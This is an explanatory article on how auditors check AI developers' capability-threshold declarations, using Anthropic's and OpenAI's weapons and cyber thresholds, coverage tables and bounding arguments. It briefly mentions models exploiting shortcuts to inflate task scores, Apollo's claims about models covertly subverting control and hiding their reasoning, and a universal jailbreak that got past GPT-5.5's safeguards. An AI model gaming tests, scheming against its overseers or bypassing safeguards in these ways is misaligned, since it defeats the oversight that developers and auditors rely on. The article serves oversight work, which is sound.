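# How auditors verify AI capability thresholds, and which conditions their checks cover

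## What a capability threshold is and who checks it

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model's developer, or a law, requires further safeguards or duties. The AI company Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and wrote in the accompanying test report, the *System Card* (2026), that it would treat the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

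Anthropic's wording on CB-1 reflects precaution more than measurement. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) explained that Opus 5.5 is broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as past that threshold. It conceded, when discussing one of those models, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold.

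The statement on CB-2 is a finding that could be wrong. It rests largely on red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. If Anthropic is too cautious about CB-1, some biologists will have harmless questions blocked. If it wrongly concludes that a model is below CB-2, it will release a model that can help design new weapons, with protections meant for a weaker one.

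### How a threshold triggers safeguards

Both thresholds come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a safety framework. In a safety framework, a developer publishes the thresholds it watches and says what it will do when a model crosses one. The purpose is to decide which abilities call for which protections before the company has a finished model it would like to sell. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

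A developer usually starts from a threat model, which is a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe, such as a novice getting step-by-step help with a pathogen. It sets the threshold at the ability a model would need to make that path possible. It then tests its models for this ability, typically during training, before release and at intervals afterwards. If a model reaches the threshold or comes close, the developer tightens security around the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to prevent theft. It also restricts what users can get the model to do, for instance with classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests.

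Not every framework fits this outline. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven included a commitment to elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools, further training or more computing power. If a developer puts little effort into elicitation, its tests can place a model below a threshold that the model would cross if someone tried harder.

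Some thresholds also apply well before release. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level must have safeguards against misuse before deployment, and one that reaches the "Critical" level must have them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. A test of the public product on launch day would come too late for the Critical level.

A threshold also doesn't fully determine the safeguards. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same side of both weapons thresholds, but gave Opus 5.5 broader protections, which also limit some legitimate biology research. According to *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on an earlier Claude model, the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. The definitions of the thresholds also change.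 ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party tracker of company terms, records that CB-2 once concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Either way, a checker needs to know which wording the developer used to interpret "below CB-2".

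### Capability thresholds and scale thresholds

CB-1 and CB-2 concern what a model can do. A scale threshold is based on a quantity, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), revenue or number of users. For example, California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish and follow a safety framework. The law exempts smaller companies and sets the cutoff at 500 million dollars of annual revenue, according to a commentary in Lawfare. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

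An accountant can read revenue from a company's books, while testers have to infer a model's ability to help with a weapon from its performance on substitute tasks, because no one will test it on a real weapon. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines the most advanced systems by capability rather than computing power or spending, because capability bears more directly on risk. SB 53 uses both revenue and capability. Revenue determines which companies must publish a framework, and the framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

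### Why the developer measures first

The developer has the model months before anyone else, and some thresholds apply during that time. It also has versions that outsiders rarely see. For example, Anthropic ran its weapons and autonomy tests on Opus 5.5 without the safeguards it adds to its products, because a filter's refusal doesn't show whether the model can do the task. Some of the evidence is also dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model failed or succeeded at a weapons task could help someone build a weapon.

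That gives developers good reason to check first, but their word is not enough. According to Brundage and colleagues, a company's staff may not foresee every way outsiders could use a system, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its own doubts. The company also decides whether a model is safe enough while competing to release it, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States found problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed before launch. This shows that outside testing can improve a model, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders would catch a wrong declaration, which is a different task.

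### Evaluation, verification and audit

Anthropic's statement about Opus 5.5 is a declaration, which is the developer's own account of where a model or training run stands against a threshold. It is based on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Outsiders also evaluated Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had access through Anthropic's programming interface for ten business days and used five tasks, along with other evidence, to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at the company. METR added that this work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold".

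Verification means using evidence beyond the claimant's word to establish whether a specific claim is true. In the same release, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems its staff had solved, and said it believed a model able to substitute for its researchers would reach 85%. Someone verifying the score would obtain the test records, confirm that the tested model was the one released, and either regrade a sample of the answers or rerun the test. METR did not set out to do this. Anthropic could still correctly write that external testing produced findings "consistent with" its conclusion about AI research, but a hurried reader could easily mistake that phrase for confirmation. METR also did not examine the chemical and biological thresholds.

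Verifying the 55.8% figure would not settle whether 85% is the right cutoff, or whether the test resembles research closely enough to matter. Those judgments are part of an audit, which is an independent examination that uses non-public information to verify claims and judge systems and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use a scale of assurance levels to grade how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

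A regime is one combination of model version, stage of use, safeguards, tools and computing budget in which a threshold applies. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a chemist with special access to Mythos and a member of the public using Fable are in different regimes. A check's coverage is the share of relevant regimes that auditors tested or can justifiably draw conclusions about from those they tested.

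Inferring that a model is below a threshold, instead of running every test, is normal and often reasonable. When Anthropic released its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, it used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons and skipped those involving human experts and participants. It reasoned that Haiku had not met the CB-2 threshold because stronger models had not. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, since Haiku did better than Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic judged that this did not matter because Haiku struggled to turn its predictions into new designs.

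### Two ways for a declaration to mislead

A developer can misstate what it tested, for example by reporting results for the released model when it tested an earlier version, or by claiming that the safeguards were off when they were on. A checker with access to the records and the model has a fair chance of catching this, because the claim is specific enough to compare with the evidence.

A declaration can also fail to mention what the developer did not test, even if every sentence in it is true. Anthropic disclosed that it had used only automated tests on Haiku 5.5. Without that disclosure, the rest of the summary would still have been accurate, and a checker who reran every reported test would have got the same results and learned nothing about the missing tests. To find such an omission, a checker needs a separate list of the regimes that the threshold covers, drawn up before anyone looks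 at the results.

Unreleased models make checking harder. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company might use its most dangerous system only internally, or offer it only to selected customers, in which case tests of public products would reveal little about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes notes on how far it covers unreleased models. These notes give a checker a starting point, but outsiders cannot confirm from a published document that the list of models is complete.

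### Who does the checking

Six bodies come up most often, and five of them depend on companies' consent. METR focuses on long, autonomous tasks and on AI research, and works under agreements with developers. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in whether models deceive the people who test or supervise them, and needs a developer's permission to test anything unreleased. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits of AI companies should operate. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is affiliated with it. None of the three bodies can compel a company to share models or documents, or to grant interviews.

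The two national institutes are government bodies without regulatory powers. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and no British statute entitles it to access. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is in a similar position. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives CAISI a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

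The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception because the EU's AI Act lets it demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Companies that do not comply can be fined.

Anyone else has to work from what developers publish. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined Anthropic's CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5.1 using only public evidence. Reviewers working this way can find a gap in the published argument, but they cannot establish whether the company ran the tests as described.

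### From voluntary frameworks to embedded evaluators

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and called it the first of its kind in a statement on the Paris AI summit. The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined afterwards. By December 2025 only twelve developers had published a framework, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name, and shifted its mission towards competitiveness and foreign threats.

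During these years, developers' promises grew faster than anyone's ability to check them. All twelve frameworks provided for accountability in some way, but that could mean either an internal board or an outside tester. By June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that laws requiring transparency were no longer enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model.

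The measures that followed that autumn were voluntary. In a September essay Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. These embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's and can watch training and talk to staff, while an ordinary outside tester receives a nearly finished model for a week or two. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already had a business partnership. At the end of the month the heads of several large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists the accord's main terms, which include internal monitoring teams, independent external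 assessments and board committees to receive the audit reports. The accord is "morally binding" but not enforceable in court.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic acted on the pledge to embed evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, got the narrower task of reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR has the deepest access but specialises in AI research and autonomy, while SecureBio, which has the least, examines the kind of judgment that Anthropic made about Opus 5.5 and CB-2.

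## Turning a declared threshold into a claim that can be checked

Even an evaluator working inside the company needs a statement precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. "The model gives attackers no meaningful uplift" is too loose, because two people can study the same test results and disagree about whether the uplift (the extra help the model provides) is meaningful. To make the statement checkable, its author has to specify the quantity, the model or system, the conditions, the date, and the rule for deciding whether a result crosses the threshold. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators report most of these items.

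Leaving out any of the five can change the answer. The playbook cites a hacking test in which the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the budget. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research warns that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested.

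The rule for which successes count can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the work. If the threshold had been ten hours, the model would have crossed it under the first count but not the second.

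### Rewriting a vague threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a useful example because the company has applied it to a model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can do either of two things. One is to find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of "all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has strong defences.

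The rewrite below covers only the exploit condition, and its numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI gives none.

1. **Quantity.** "Many" systems becomes a count out of ten named browsers, operating systems and other products, chosen before testing starts. An exploit counts if it runs the attacker's commands on a fully updated copy. "All severity levels" could mean one exploit at each level or the ability to manage even the worst, so the rewrite has to choose. Here, only exploits of the most severe class count.
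2. **Model or system.** "Astra" becomes one saved version of the model, together with its harness, the software that lets it use tools and keep track of its work. The claim also names the safeguards. OpenAI's published benchmark results for Astra reflect a special access level, Daybreak Blue, and not the default product.
3. **Conditions.** The claim lists the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts. "Without human intervention" becomes no human input after the opening instruction.
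4. **Date.** A flaw that nobody knew about in June may be public by August, so the claim gives the days of testing and the software updates installed on each target.
5. **Rule.** The model has crossed if it succeeds on three or more of the ten systems and outside experts confirm that the flaws were new. If its success rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, a lower count is "undetermined", not "below".

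A denial that Astra has reached the threshold might then read: "Between August 1 and 14, this version of Astra, with these tools and no safeguards, broke fewer than three of the ten systems in 50 attempts at each, and its success rate had levelled off." A checker could refute this by finding a third broken system in the test records.

The original wording doesn't allow that. OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra broke both, and the company concluded that it was Critical. Whether two systems count as "many" hardly matters when a developer decides that its model has crossed the threshold. But another developer could look at the same evidence, write that two are not many, and declare its model below the threshold, and outsiders could not prove it wrong.

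The rewritten claim uses ten systems to represent all hardened systems, so a model might fail on these ten and succeed on others. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should make developers state and justify such assumptions, including that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real danger and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. If a developer can't justify them adequately, Barnett and Thiergart would have development stop. This rule is severe because, as they also think, nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well.

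### Three claims that need different evidence

When a developer says it handled a model according to its framework, it may mean that the model has not crossed a threshold, that the developer carried out the assessment it promised, or that the required safeguards were in place. Readers often treat these as the same claim, but any one can be true while the others are false.

A claim that a model has not crossed a threshold is false if anyone gets the model to do what the threshold describes, even once, under conditions the threshold covers. An outside tester's single success therefore refutes the claim, however often the company's own testers failed.

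To refute the claim that an assessment took place, a checker needs records, such as a test log dated after the release or one for a different version of the model. Precise commitments are easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Naver, a South Korean company, committed to evaluating its models every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold. A checker could use Naver's test dates to see whether it kept to the three-month interval. Outsiders can see some broken commitments for themselves. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, despite its commitment to share those results. We can't tell from the omission whether Grok 4 had crossed a threshold.

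A developer can claim that its safeguards were in place, or make the stronger claim that they were good enough. Configuration records could refute the first claim by showing that a filter was off for some users, and a successful attack can refute the second. For example, expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards and drew prohibited answers to the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

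A claim that safeguards are sufficient is hard to refute if the developer never says what would count as failure. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone with the test set could check both figures. But OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its announcement didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low.

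Readers can also mistake a claim about safeguards for a claim about capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. That description does not establish that anyone had measured the model above the High threshold.

### How developers word their declarations

OpenAI has worded its cybersecurity claims in several ways. It stated outright that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity", though it expected models to cross the threshold soon. It repeated the phrase for GPT-5.2-Codex.

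OpenAI changed its approach on February 5, 2026. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the new model reached High but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High and turned on the matching safeguards. The card also states that the model does not reach High on AI self-improvement, a claim that attracted less notice.

OpenAI changed Astra's status three times in under four weeks. On August 7, after a few days of internal tests, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On August 18, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, it declared that Astra met the threshold.

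"Cannot rule out" describes only what the developer doesn't know, so the reader has to look for what the developer did next. In February OpenAI applied its full High-level safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. In August it tightened security around Astra, monitored all use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new controls.

That pause shows why the date belongs in the claim. OpenAI's Critical safeguards apply during development, so they must be in place as soon as a model gains the ability. OpenAI announced its doubt on August 7, but Astra may have had the ability earlier. Some work on Astra had evidently been running under weaker controls, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework. A checker would want to know the earliest saved version of Astra that could have passed the same tests.

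A precautionary declaration needs less checking than a denial, partly for a logical reason. Let *R* be the set of regimes a threshold covers, *a*(*r*) the model's ability in regime *r*, and *T* the threshold:

- "Crossed" means that *a*(*r*) ≥ *T* for at least one *r* in *R*.
- "Not crossed" means that *a*(*r*) < *T* for every *r* in *R*.

One good demonstration is enough to prove that a model has crossed a threshold, but proving that it hasn't requires evidence about every regime. For OpenAI's Critical threshold, that evidence also has to rule out both of the threshold's conditions. A developer that treats its model as past the threshold "as a precaution" doesn't have to prove either claim, because it has already accepted the duties that come with crossing it.

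Wrongly denying that a model has crossed a capability threshold does more harm than needless caution, as with Anthropic's weapons thresholds. When a developer declares a threshold crossed as a precaution, an auditor can therefore spend less time on the model's ability and more on whether the safeguards work.

When a framework has several levels, treating a model as having reached one level can also place it below the next. By treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, OpenAI also placed it below Critical, and in August it wrote that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. Anthropic likewise assumed that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but denied that it had reached CB-2. The claim to check is that the model falls below the higher level, and a cautious tone about the lower level can draw attention away from it.

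### How precisely frameworks define their thresholds

Most frameworks give auditors little they can check. Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and combined the results across four equally weighted areas. One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

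Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds, it would have scored 39%, its lowest score across the four areas.

Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds, and phrases like "meaningful uplift" were often undefined. OpenAI did better with one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement, which specifies a quantity and a baseline. The threshold is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Reasonable people could still disagree about what counts as a generation, just as they could about what would "dramatically" accelerate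 research, a question METR considered for Opus 5.5.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, so a developer could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything, or badly despite good unpublished practices. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings also depend on the criteria used. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The finding about undefined terms is more reliable than the rankings because anyone can confirm it by reading the frameworks.

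Some of the scored texts have since changed. Anthropic's scores cover version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced with version 3 in February 2026 and has since revised again, including the wording of CB-2. For other companies, it is worth checking that the scored version is still in force before citing the score.

Revising a framework can make it less precise. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber. The final framework, published that August, left them out. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened promise.

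### Apollo's claim-based evaluations

On September 30, 2026, Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, a framework that proposes that embedded evaluators assess specific claims and report on them publicly. The next day, Apollo applied the framework to scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It set out four claims that every safety case about scheming must make. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

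In November OpenAI agreed to a pilot in which six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims they will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

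These claims are about what models tend to do, not whether they have crossed a capability threshold, but the format would suit thresholds too. Each claim is specific enough that a counterexample would weaken it. The claims also depend on one another. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence, so Apollo can't rely much on that record until it has tested detectability.

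According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. These limits make clear which model and date a finding covers, but a favourable finding won't automatically apply to the next model. thezvi objects more broadly that none of the four outside groups OpenAI signed up will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will study models, tests and monitors, but not whether OpenAI carried out the assessments it promised.

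### When to leave a threshold to judgement

In a passage that METR reproduces, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that they offer flexibility across models and contexts while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing.

OpenAI's experience with Astra gives this argument some support. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into the training data. It built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. If its framework had defined Critical as 90% on ExploitBench, OpenAI would have had to base a major decision on a test it no longer trusted. A developer can also aim to stay just below a fixed number. And some dangers are hard to quantify. For example, a biologist reading a model's plan for an experiment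 may spot a fatal error, or an alarming insight, that no scoring scheme anticipated.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless requires companies that sign it to define risk tiers that are "measurable". Judgement can also satisfy most of the five-part test. Before testing begins, a company can name the experts who will decide, the version they will examine, the evidence they will see and the kind of finding that would lead them to conclude the model has crossed the threshold. Afterwards, it can publish their reasons, including any dissent.

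Stelling and colleagues partly allow for this in their scoring. They mark down phrases like "we may consider", but on some criteria they credit outside audits even without a firm public commitment from the company, since an auditor can verify what the company does. Microsoft's argument is persuasive for the choice of tests, which has to change as models improve, but much weaker for the deciding rule. If that rule is left open, a developer could see the results before choosing the cutoff.

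## Listing the conditions a threshold covers and those the tests reach

The claim that a model has not crossed a threshold covers every relevant condition, but testers never have time to check them all. An auditor tracks the gap in a coverage table, listing the conditions before looking at any results and then marking the ones that someone tested.

### How to build a coverage table

The auditor begins with the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, for example, so its table has to include versions of the model that are still in training. The auditor then lists the conditions that could change what a model can do, or what people can get from it. Eight dimensions usually matter:

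| Dimension | Typical settings |
|---|---|
| Model version | Checkpoints (versions saved during training), research models, small releases, variants for one customer |
| Stage | Training, internal testing and use, release |
| Safeguards | On, relaxed for approved customers, off |
| Tools and computing budget | No tools, web search, running code, several agents together; small or large budget |
| Further training by customers | None, ordinary business data, data chosen to add a dangerous skill |
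| Risk domain | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI research |
| Language | English, other widely used languages, languages with little training data |
| Time since the test | Days, months, or longer than the developer's usual gap between updates |

A model's stage, before or after release, is easy to overlook because most products can't hurt the public until they are sold. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains how an AI model can do harm earlier. Thieves can steal its weights, and employees can misuse it even if the company never releases it. Testing before release does little to address the risk of theft. The language of a request matters mostly when the safeguards are on, since a filter tuned on English may miss the same request in another language.

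Each row should describe a whole system, including the tools and filters around the model. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with strong benchmark scores may still fail once a company adds its own data, guardrails and search tools. But whole systems are harder to measure. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons when testing moves from a model to a system, and then to several agents. An auditor may therefore need more runs per row to get an equally reliable answer.

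The auditor then gives each regime one of three marks. "Tested" means someone ran the evaluation in that regime and the auditor has seen the records. "Inferred" means nobody ran it there, but the auditor has a reason to expect a particular result and states that reason precisely enough for a critic to challenge. The auditor marks every other regime "untested" and notes why.

Auditors often leave conditions untested because they lack time or money. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra, received four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder hacking test. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

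### A worked example with 180 regimes

Suppose a company has five versions of a model: the released one, a smaller, cheaper one, a late training checkpoint, an internal research model, and one that a customer has trained further. Each can run with no tools, with web search, with code execution, or in a full agent harness with a large computing budget. The filters can be standard, relaxed or off, and the threshold covers three domains. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 regimes, without counting separate rows for stage, language and time.

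An auditor tests the released model with no tools and with code execution, with standard filters and with none, in all three domains. This comes to 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 regimes, or 6.7% of the total. If the model stayed below the threshold in all of them, part of the finished table might look like this:

| Version | Tools | Safeguards | Domain | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Code execution | Off | Hacking | Tested | Auditor ran it |
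| Released | Code execution | Relaxed | Hacking | Inferred | Model stayed below the threshold even with filters off |
| Released | Web search | Off | Hacking | Untested | Search may supply facts that code execution doesn't |
| Small | Code execution | Off | Hacking | Inferred | Did worse than the released model on every hacking test both took |
| Research | Full harness | Off | Hacking | Untested | Company gave no access |
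| Customer-trained | Code execution | Standard | Biology | Untested | Auditor doesn't know the training data |

The 6.7% figure is a poor summary of this audit because it depends on how finely the auditor divides the settings, even when the model and the evidence stay the same. If two search engines count as separate tool settings, the total rises to 225 regimes and the 12 tests cover 5.3% of them. If the company persuades the auditor to merge "relaxed" and "off", the total falls to 120 and coverage rises to 10%.

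The percentage also doesn't measure how well the auditor chose the tests. Software testers often try to cover every pair of settings at least once, because many faults appear when two particular conditions combine. The example contains 83 such pairs, such as "research model with web search" or "filters off in biology". The 12 tests cover only 23 of them, since they all use one version. Covering every pair takes at least 20 tests, because the five versions and four tool settings alone form 20 pairs, and each test includes only one of those. Twenty tests are enough here if the auditor rotates the safeguards and domains across them. They would raise the raw percentage only from 6.7% to 11.1%, but coverage of pairs from 28% to 100%.

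A test plan that covers every pair of settings could still miss a danger that appears only when three are combined, such as a customer-trained version with code execution and no filters. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 60 tests.

### Weighting the regimes by risk

A simple count gives a small chatbot without tools the same weight as a research model in a full agent harness. An auditor can correct for this by giving each regime *r* a weight *w*(*r*) based on how likely it is to cross the threshold and how much harm would follow. Weighted coverage is the total weight of the tested regimes divided by the total weight of all regimes.

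In the example, the auditor might give the released model 40% of the weight among versions. For tool access, the weights might be 5% for no tools, 10% for web search, 25% for code execution and 60% for the full harness. For filters, they might be 20% for standard, 30% for relaxed and 50% for none. If the weight of a regime is the product of these shares, the audit covers 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 8.4% of the risk. Replacing the tests without tools with tests in the full harness would raise coverage to 0.40 × 0.85 × 0.70 = 23.8% while keeping the total at 12 tests.

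These weights are judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If the auditor thinks the research model is the main danger and cuts the released model's share to 10%, the better audit's result drops from 23.8% to about 6%. Multiplying the shares also assumes that the dimensions don't interact, but missing filters may matter more for a model with tools than for one without. An auditor should fix the weights before testing and publish them with the result, so that readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate it with their own.

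### The bounding argument

An auditor can often avoid most of the 180 tests by testing the most capable regime and inferring the rest. In the notation used for "crossed" and "not crossed", let *r*\* be the regime the auditor tests. The argument runs:

1. *a*(*r*\*) < *T*: the model is below the threshold in the tested regime.
2. *a*(*r*) ≤ *a*(*r*\*) for every *r* in *R*: no other regime exceeds the tested one.
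3. Therefore *a*(*r*) < *T* for every *r* in *R*.

In the example, the auditor could test the released model in the full harness with the filters off, once in each of the three domains. If it stays below the threshold each time, the auditor can conclude that it would do so in all 36 regimes that involve it. If the small model is weaker in every domain, the same conclusion applies to its 36 regimes, which brings coverage to 40% and leaves 108 regimes uncovered. The EU's code of practice allows a related shortcut for models "similarly safe" to one that a developer has already assessed.

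The argument depends mostly on the second step. That step is reasonable when one regime only restricts another, because losing a tool or gaining a filter seldom makes a model more capable. Switching off the filters may not be enough to find the upper limit, though, since the model's training may still lead it to refuse. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors also test versions without guardrails, such as "helpful-only" models that developers haven't trained to refuse.

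Anyone can download gpt-oss's weights, and OpenAI can't control what others train the model to do. OpenAI therefore tried to find an upper limit on how dangerous the model could become by training versions for dangerous tasks and testing them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a case in which outsiders reviewed the methods and evidence from such worst-case experiments but ran no independent evaluations, because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure. Reviewers in that position can find flaws in the reasoning, but they can't easily show that someone else would have trained a more dangerous version.

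The premise is weakest when an auditor compares different models, because their ranking changes from task to task. Haiku 5.5 outdid larger models on part of the RNA test, and a version that a customer trained on laboratory data might beat the released model in biology while doing worse at everything else, so the auditor needs to find the most capable regime separately for each domain. A research model unknown to the auditor could be more capable than all of them. Arms inspectors face a similar problem, and they put a lot of effort into looking for undeclared sites.

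Computing budget causes a different problem, because there may be no most capable setting to test. In the UK hacking test, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, the largest budget anyone had tried, and a richer attacker could spend more.

The argument also works only if the model stays below the threshold. If the model crosses it with its filters off, the result doesn't show whether the filtered product is safe, and the auditor has to test the filters themselves. The argument is also limited to what models can do, not what they tend to do. A less capable version may be more inclined to deceive its users, so a clean result from the strongest model doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the others.

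### Abstraction errors

The conclusion about a company can be wrong even when every line of the coverage table is right. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds. The error is treating a part, or a simplified picture, as if it were enough to judge the whole.

Portfolio blindness means auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. An auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled and never look at an internal tool with wider permissions. In the worked example, all 12 tests cover one of the five versions. A favourable report on that version would be accurate, and would mislead only readers who took it as an assessment of the whole company.

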